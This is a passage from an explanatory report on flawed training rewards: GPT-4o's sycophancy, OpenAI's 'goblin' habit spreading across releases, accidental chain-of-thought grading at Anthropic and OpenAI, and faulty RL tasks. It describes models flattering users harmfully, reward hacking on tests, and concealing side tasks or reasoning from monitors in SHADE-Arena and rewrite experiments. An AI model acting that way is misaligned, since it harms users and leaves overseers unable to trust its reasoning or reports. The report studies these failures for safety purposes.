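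The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, but users protested and it restored access for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI shut the model down in February 2026. By then 13 lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm to users. The lawsuits are poor evidence about HH in particular, because it was in general use for less than a week.

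### Approval counted twice

OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then treated users' approval in the A/B test as evidence that the model was good. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of paired comparisons, a measure that the A/B test uses too. The test could therefore confirm that the model had learned to please people, but not reveal that this was the wrong aim. A larger trial would not have helped, because adding users reduces random error but does not correct any preference for flattery that they share.

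People can also approve of things that aren't good for them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models.

Han and colleagues also propose using hearts both in training and in release decisions. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the predicted rate of hearts closely matched changes in the real rate (a correlation of 0.95), so they suggest checking the prediction before each release and stopping any model that would do worse. But Meta had not trained any of those ten directly to win hearts. The version that kept saying goodbye would have passed this check with the best score of the three. Han and colleagues do advise using the check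 only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Microsoft had seen a harmful change succeed in an A/B test more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on the search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more relevant relative to the search results. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to be an improvement.

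To find a better measure, the team broke the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, and more queries per session can mean that people are struggling to find an answer. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

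This remedy would probably not have caught HH, because people also came back to HH more often. Bad search results annoy users, who may eventually go elsewhere, but people can enjoy flattery that harms them. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's first promise after the rollback, which was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so measuring return visits may have some of the same faults as measuring approval.

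### A bug or a misspecification?

The argument for calling this a bug is that OpenAI wanted a combined reward that discouraged sycophancy but built one that encouraged it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". It also quotes Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, who said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

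The case that the metric was misspecified is stronger than the case that it was buggy. The ratings measured what users liked, and users sometimes like being agreed with. OpenAI has reported no error in counting the ratings or combining the signals, and a system message is an instruction to the model, not a metric.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how such a preference gets into a model, proving that optimising a reward makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. To measure how often this happens, they used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions.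 Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. They conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves and not from a failure to model them.

Some human judgments have this fault more than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three datasets of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable overall, with the gap often widest where agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which asks annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won. A thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user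 is more like a Chatbot Arena vote than a Community Alignment judgment, so OpenAI might have had a better proxy if it had asked different people or a different question.

### Whether sycophancy can now block a launch

On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an imperfect measure or testers' impressions. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

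By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a test for sycophancy and had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on the offline test, against 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of answers, which the trial of HH had not done. But OpenAI did not set out a score that a model must reach. If it used the same or a similar grader for training and testing, the results are weaker evidence than they appear.

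The launch tests for GPT-5 still had gaps. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion or mania. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default model of 15 August, launched before these tests existed, gave acceptable answers in only 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the delusion and mania cases. An updated model reached 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often the August model failed in ordinary use.

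OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Later models seem less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour, but sycophancy was not among the reasons it gave, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, had sections on mental health,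 deception and obeying restrictions, but none with sycophancy in its title. OpenAI may test for it under another heading. No sycophancy test is publicly known to have stopped a launch, and there is no known pass mark comparable to the release thresholds that developers set for dangerous capabilities.

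## The goblin habit in GPT-5 models: a style reward that spread across releases

A later fault in an OpenAI reward did much less harm than the GPT-4o update, but it lasted through several releases. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one optional style of conversation. Few users had chosen that style, but the habit also reached users who had not, and it persisted in a model that never offered the option.

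### The Nerdy reward

ChatGPT users can choose a preset personality. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) lists eight, including Friendly, Cynical and Nerdy, which had been available since earlier that year. The system prompt for Nerdy told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor, to show enthusiasm for science and critical thinking, and to undercut pretension with playful language.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also rewarded its models for using the Nerdy style in answers written under that prompt. The reward signal turned out to give especially high scores to metaphors with creatures. OpenAI has not said whether people or a model gave the scores, or what instructions they followed.

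Even a slight preference for a rare word can make it much more common. If answers with the word score Δ higher than similar answers without it, training multiplies the odds of the word by exp(Δ/β), by the formula from the GPT-2 example. Suppose β is 0.05, as in the GPT-4o example, and Δ is also 0.05, where scores run from 0 to 1. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so a word that appeared in 0.1% of answers would appear in 0.27%.

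### How OpenAI found the reward

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

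These figures show that something changed around the launch, but they don't identify the cause. GPT-5.1 had a warmer default tone, and early testers found it playful. OpenAI added a preset called Quirky on the same day. Either change could have increased mentions of creatures. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for the word would have spread more evenly across personalities. However, the concentration alone does not show that training was at fault, because a prompt that asks for playful language might make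 any model use the word more often, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare how the reward signals in training had scored rollouts with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same task. Keeping the task the same matters because a question about a fantasy novel may bring up goblins and also earn unusual scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, scoring the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

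If the reward favoured neither kind of answer, that share should be around half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that can produce 76.2%. With 21 independent datasets, chance would give a share that high only about once in 75 audits. The percentage does not show how large the advantage was. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the word, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. A cleaner test would replace the goblin with an ordinary comparison, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score both versions.

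Such a test would also help settle whether the reward had a bug or was misspecified. It had a bug if it gave extra credit for the creatures themselves, and it was misspecified if it only measured playfulness, since creature metaphors are playful. A reward that scores each answer separately cannot detect overuse, because one goblin in one answer can be charming and the overuse is visible only across many answers.

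### Spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other conversations. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the rate rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it would rise from 0.03% to about 0.09% without it. Such transfer is plausible because a model uses the same parameters whatever the prompt, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

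If the two rates grow in proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. The 78-fold gap among ChatGPT's users may therefore come more from the prompt than from where OpenAI applied the reward.

The parallel rise is only a correlation. Another reward in the same training run, such as one for a warmer tone, could have raised both rates. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, and it has not published such a run. OpenAI concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

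In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on much smaller models, partly because of the goblin case. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to mention goblins in answers to all kinds of questions. Every training example in a run had the same system prompt, and the researchers then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and others. In one experiment, they trained some models first with no system prompt and then with a specific one. The table gives averages over three specific prompts.

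| Goblin training | Answers with "goblin" under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

They also trained a model under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The word was 62 percentage points more common under that line than under other prompts, so it mostly stayed with the prompt used in training. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the word spread widely, and the smaller model used it in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. A habit generally spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default state and containment was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

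A habit taught under a Nerdy prompt therefore need not appear under other prompts. But these models imitated examples, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model that could cheat on programming tasks by supplying its own test function. It learned to cheat in 50% of answers under the training prompt, and it cheated in 54% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. The training prompt described an ordinary expert programmer, though, so it is unclear whether a habit rewarded under a more distinctive character would spread as far.

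The two-stage result suggests one way the leak could have happened at OpenAI. If a model had already learned to use the word in ordinary conversation, later training under the Nerdy prompt would have spread it more easily. Model-written training data could have provided that earlier exposure.

### Spread to later models

OpenAI describes how fine-tuning on answers from earlier models can create a loop. Playful answers get high scores, and some of them contain the word "goblin", so the word becomes more common in the rollouts. OpenAI then uses some rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them is more likely to use the word.

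The effect can compound. In the invented example, one round of training raised the word's frequency from 0.1% to 0.27%. If the next model starts at that level and trains on the same reward, the frequency rises to 0.73%, and then to 2% in the model after that.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as well, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not report how many examples there were, or how many came from answers under the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the Nerdy reward, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. Separating the effect of the data from that of the reward would require training a second copy of the model with the same rewards on filtered data.

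| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 and keeps the Nerdy option. A check later that month finds more goblins |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking arrives in ChatGPT |
| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI retires Nerdy |
| Late April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, without Nerdy |
| 28 April 2026 | *Wired* reports that Codex has an instruction against goblins |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

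OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said the Nerdy personality was being retired to simplify the options and improve response quality, and did not mention goblins. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell, but this did not require any change to the model, because by the earlier figures, moving every Nerdy user to the default personality would cut mentions by about two thirds.

Retiring the Nerdy option removed a prompt but didn't change the models' parameters. It also came too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, though it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 acquired it.

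The increase does not appear in every kind of test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an informal test in which five models each gave a single word beginning with "g", ten times. GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" most often, GPT-5.4 gave it three times, and GPT-5.5 never did. The samples are tiny, and picking a word is a different task from writing a metaphor. A team that relied on this test would have missed the habit in GPT-5.5.

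### The patch

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes could help only models it had not yet trained. Employees had noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but it released GPT-5.5 with the habit and added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It appears twice in the more than 3,500 words that Codex gives the model before it starts work, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

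The instruction seems to work where it applies. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* repeated the word test with the Codex prompt, and none of the five models chose "goblin". OpenAI described the instruction as a fix for Codex, but people also use these models in ChatGPT. On 5 May, TidBITS published eight goblin phrases from one ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

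Instructions can also leave a trained habit partly in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, then told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none.

They had more success preventing a habit from spreading. Their method adds a KL penalty like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, but measures it on answers without a system prompt. The model can then learn a new style under one prompt while its default answers stay close to those of the original model. In the smaller model, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%with this method, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use the penalty without knowing which unwanted habit to expect. OpenAI has not said whether it has tried anything similar.

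### Why a word was easy to trace

Most training faults show up as a falling test score or a jump in some measurement, but OpenAI says this one did not. People noticed it because they kept reading the same odd word. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI caught the habit only because a text search could find it. A reward could also change how often a model uses its tools, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question, and searching for a single word would not reveal any of these changes.

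If the Nerdy reward had encouraged overconfidence instead, OpenAI would have needed a grader to count overconfident answers, and the grader would have made mistakes. It might have caught 80% of overconfident answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If the true rate then rose from 1% to 2.75%, the same 175% increase as for "goblin", the share of flagged answers would rise only from 10.7% to 11.9%. A team could easily dismiss that relative increase of about 11% as ordinary variation between releases. The comparison of answers to the same task would also be less reliable, because most of the answers in the "overconfident" group would have been flagged by mistake.

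The forum post also argues that rewards probably leak in this way far more often than the known cases suggest. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the leaks that left no obvious trace. Even with a word to search for, OpenAI took months after the first measurement to find the cause. Its remedy also depended on the word. Some experiments have found that traits can pass through model-written data without any words that reveal them, and a filter for "goblin" cannot remove such traits.

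## Chains of thought shown to graders by mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

When a bad habit doesn't show up as a telltale word, developers can look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their graders had received this text by mistake during reinforcement learning. Training a model on scores for its reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that scores well, whatever it then does. The error can therefore also make the chain of thought less reliable for the companies and outside evaluators who use it to judge whether a model is safe.

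### Why developers read the reasoning but try not to grade it

In an experiment that OpenAI described in March 2025, a model received partly written software and had to make all the tests pass. A second model, the monitor, read the first model's chain of thought, actions and final output, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

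The method works because a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning while it produces one token, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, argues that a model would find it much harder to carry out a complicated plan without leaving traces in this text. A simple intention might leave no trace. Models often omit unflattering facts from their reasoning, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons.

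Outside evaluators also use chains of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

An invented example shows how grading can make this evidence unreliable. Before training, a model solves programming tasks honestly in 90% of attempts. In 9% it cheats and admits this in its reasoning, and in 1% it cheats without mentioning it. Honest attempts earn 0.90 on average and cheating attempts earn 0.95, because cheating attempts fail fewer tests. A grader that sees the reasoning deducts 0.2 when the model admits cheating. The table applies the formula from the GPT-2 example, with β at 0.05.

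| Episodes in which the grader sees the reasoning | Model cheats and admits it | Model cheats silently | Share of cheating visible in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 19.9% | 2.3% | 89% |
| 8% | 16.1% | 2.5% | 87% |
| All | 0.5% | 2.9% | 14% |

Always showing the grader the reasoning is tempting because it cuts total cheating from 23% to 3%, but a monitor that reads the reasoning would then find cheating in only 0.5% of attempts and miss most of what remains. The middle rows, which use the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for two of their models, show little change. However, they assume that the exposure is spread evenly over all tasks, and Anthropic's error affected only a few kinds of task. On those, a model could learn behavior closer to that in the bottom row, and it might carry the habit over to other tasks, as OpenAI's models seem to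 have done with goblins.

Anthropic has tested how well a model can disguise its behaviour when it gets feedback. It took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Reinforcement learning also gives a model repeated feedback, but only as a score.

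### Anthropic's incidents

The earliest case concerns Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its pilot report on sabotage risk that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, and its staff had misunderstood one another about it. This became clear only when METR, which was reviewing the report, asked about it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, then investigated further, found that it might not be, and revised parts of its report.

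The pressure mattered because one of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic supported this claim partly with three tests that all monitored the model's reasoning in some form. METR objected that a model could learn during training to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, especially under this kind of pressure. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

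The Opus 4 case is hard to call a bug because Anthropic had not yet decided what its graders should see. It had made that decision by the time of the later cases. Anthropic moved away from training pressure on the chain of thought with its models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In December 2025 it amended the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

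Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had caused the reward signal to take account of the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (scored rollouts). Most of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure. During the training of Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic did not give the share of episodes for either. It later reported that the error had also affected 7.8% of episodes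 in the training of Opus 4.7.

### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of this post, one reader argued that the error could have had no effect because the reward on these tasks depends on whether the model did the job, not on its thoughts. Another reader replied that a reward model's instructions may well include general rules of conduct. Even a reward model that checks only whether the task was completed might mark down a stated intention to cheat.

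Each argument holds for some graders. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet would ignore the reasoning. But Anthropic reports that reward models sometimes received the reasoning too, and accepts that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning. It has not published how many episodes involved reward models. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, but those episodes concerned misuse, where a worrying line of reasoning seems more likely to have changed the score.

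One test, SHADE-Arena, suggests that something did change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In it, a model has to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a weaker model that monitors it. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at avoiding detection only when the monitor could read its reasoning. With extended reasoning switched off, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 16% of attempts, against 26% for Opus 4.5. When both models had a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't read, they did about equally well.

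Pressure on the reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Anthropic suggested two before it disclosed the larger error: Opus 4.6 had learned from reasoning that earlier models wrote, and it sometimes put passages that resembled reasoning in its answers. To separate the causes, the company would have to train a copy of the model without the error and run the test again.

In SHADE-Arena attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning.

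Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in its choice of words. It fine-tuned one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning for 11,000 mathematics problems and another on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the exact wording had carried useful hidden information, the second copy should have done worse, but the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the model's mathematical reasoning, but the test could not detect intentions that the model never writes down, which are the main concern when a grader penalises admissions.

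### OpenAI's disclosure

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a "limited amount" of accidental chain-of-thought grading that had affected released models. The company tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on chains of thought because it uses them to detect reward hacking and monitor its internal agents.

OpenAI found the problem after building a system that automatically detects graders being shown chains of thought and running it on past training runs. The graders were language models. The affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5% of the rollouts, and GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. The fullest outside account is Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026).

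OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, based mainly on two findings. First, graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Second, a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

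The company also described experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties the company examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied grading pressure to more samples than the accident had in any released model.

### Redwood's arithmetic

Redwood's staff read a draft of OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI answered their most important questions in the published version. Redwood mostly agreed with the conclusions. It thought the evidence was strong enough to rule out a large, easily measured effect, but not a rare and very important one.

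Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and that the grader lowered the score only in those. The share of training involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

which is about one rollout in 67,000. (Redwood's post gives the product as 0.015%, ten times too much.) The model could learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not move.

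Comparing graders could also miss the effect. Redwood considers it plausible that graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time when their instructions differ. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an increase from 3% to 3.1% would take roughly 460,000 comparisons for each pair of graders. OpenAI could run a far more sensitive test by inserting an admission of a power-seeking goal into the reasoning, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score falls.

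Even 0.0015% of a large training run can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would put the affected part at 150 million tokens. It argues that the affected part could exceed the reinforcement learning in almost all the published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. OpenAI treats the size of the run as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check Redwood's guess.

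The multiplication error weakens the argument, because Redwood used the larger figure in this comparison. That figure, about 1.5 billion tokens under pressure, does fit another of Redwood's scenarios, in which access to the reasoning shifts the score in 1% of the affected rollouts, whatever their subject. But Redwood expects that a dangerous effect this broad would probably have shown up in the monitorability score. OpenAI's tests were therefore more likely to catch this scenario than the one involving fewer tokens.

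The figure of 0.0015% also understates the pressure against mentioning power, because it includes rollouts in which power never comes up, and those do not weaken the pressure. The pressure depends on how often a mention lowers the model's reward, which is 1.5% of the time if mentions are equally common throughout training. Using the same formula and β as in the table, losing a full point of reward in 1.5% of cases would cut the odds of a mention by about a quarter. A weaker KL penalty would allow a larger drop.

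Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals. Even in that case, it expected the models' reasoning to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. The bigger problem would be losing early evidence that a model has bad goals.

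This verdict depends on some trust in OpenAI. Redwood wrote that the analysis looks very reasonable if the reader assumes the undisclosed facts are favourable, but would not convince anyone who suspects OpenAI of selecting facts to reassure readers. Redwood suggested a more informative measurement that OpenAI had not published, which would take the average difference between the scores of graders that could see the reasoning and those that could not, and divide it by the normal spread of rewards in training. This would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

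### Inheritance by later models

Redwood warned that a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass this habit on to later models when OpenAI fine-tunes them on the earlier model's outputs, much as goblins reached the training data for GPT-5.5. One reader of Redwood's review thought such fine-tuning might do harm even if the earlier model's reasoning were sound, because it could teach the new model that reasoning should look nice.

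Anthropic has documented a chain of this kind. Opus 4.6's training started from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview also trained at an early stage on transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also passed some of the transcripts through filters that could read the reasoning, which may have favoured reasoning that looked harmless. Correcting the graders does not undo any of this, and searching the data cannot recover thoughts that earlier models left out.

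Accidental grading may not be the main reason models leave things out of their chains of thought. Training that scores only the answers can also change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. His main explanation is that Claude does not sharply separate reasoning from answering and sometimes thinks in the answer, which graders are supposed to see. Redwood therefore advised companies and activists not to focus too much on preventing accidental grading.

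### Poor process or a minor lapse

Redwood mainly criticized Anthropic's development process. Anthropic had already found one exposure in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argued that it should then have changed the process to prevent another. Redwood speculated that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking what all the graders received. It estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading a sample of the graders' inputs, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to set up a process that caught most tasks with this kind of error before training.

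There is also a case for leniency. Anthropic reported the errors itself, and it relied little on the chain of thought in arguing that Mythos Preview was safe. Redwood accepted that protecting the reasoning had therefore not been a top priority, and did not consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

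There is fairly strong evidence of poor process, though only weak evidence that the exposure did harm. One error got into the training of at least four models. Anthropic disclosed the small exposure in Opus 4.6 two months before it disclosed the large one in the same model. It reviewed its training tasks in advance and fixed many faults, but in that review Anthropic was looking for opportunities for reward hacking and mismatches between instructions and rewards.

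OpenAI's experience suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent these accidents. When Redwood criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, and it had heard that OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into this. At most about a month later, OpenAI disclosed accidents of its own. Before OpenAI ran an automated scan, the lack of known incidents was poor evidence that there were none.

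After the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was improving its real-time detection of chain-of-thought grading, safeguards against such grading, monitorability stress tests and internal guidance. It also committed to publishing monitorability results in the system cards of future reasoning models.

The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has a section called "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Nearby sections cover other lapses, including agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

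When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, it found that in a small share of training episodes, some of the model's reasoning never appeared in the text it wrote. Anthropic had not seen this lead to more misbehaviour, but concluded that reading the chain of thought may no longer be enough to monitor the most capable models reliably.

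## Reinforcement-learning tasks with wrong answers, leaked solutions or missing information

A training task can itself be faulty, and then even a grader that works perfectly rewards the wrong thing. When the grader is a program, as is common in mathematics and programming, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each task needs a problem, the material the model may use to solve it, and an answer key or a set of tests.

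A common way to train on such tasks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

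This limits the harm that a wrong answer key can do. Suppose the right answer is 24, the key has 48, and the model makes eight attempts. If it answers 24 every time, all eight score zero and nothing changes. If it answers 48 once, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct ones get −0.38 each. A wrong key is therefore most harmful when it lists a mistake that the model already makes.

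### A wrong answer key

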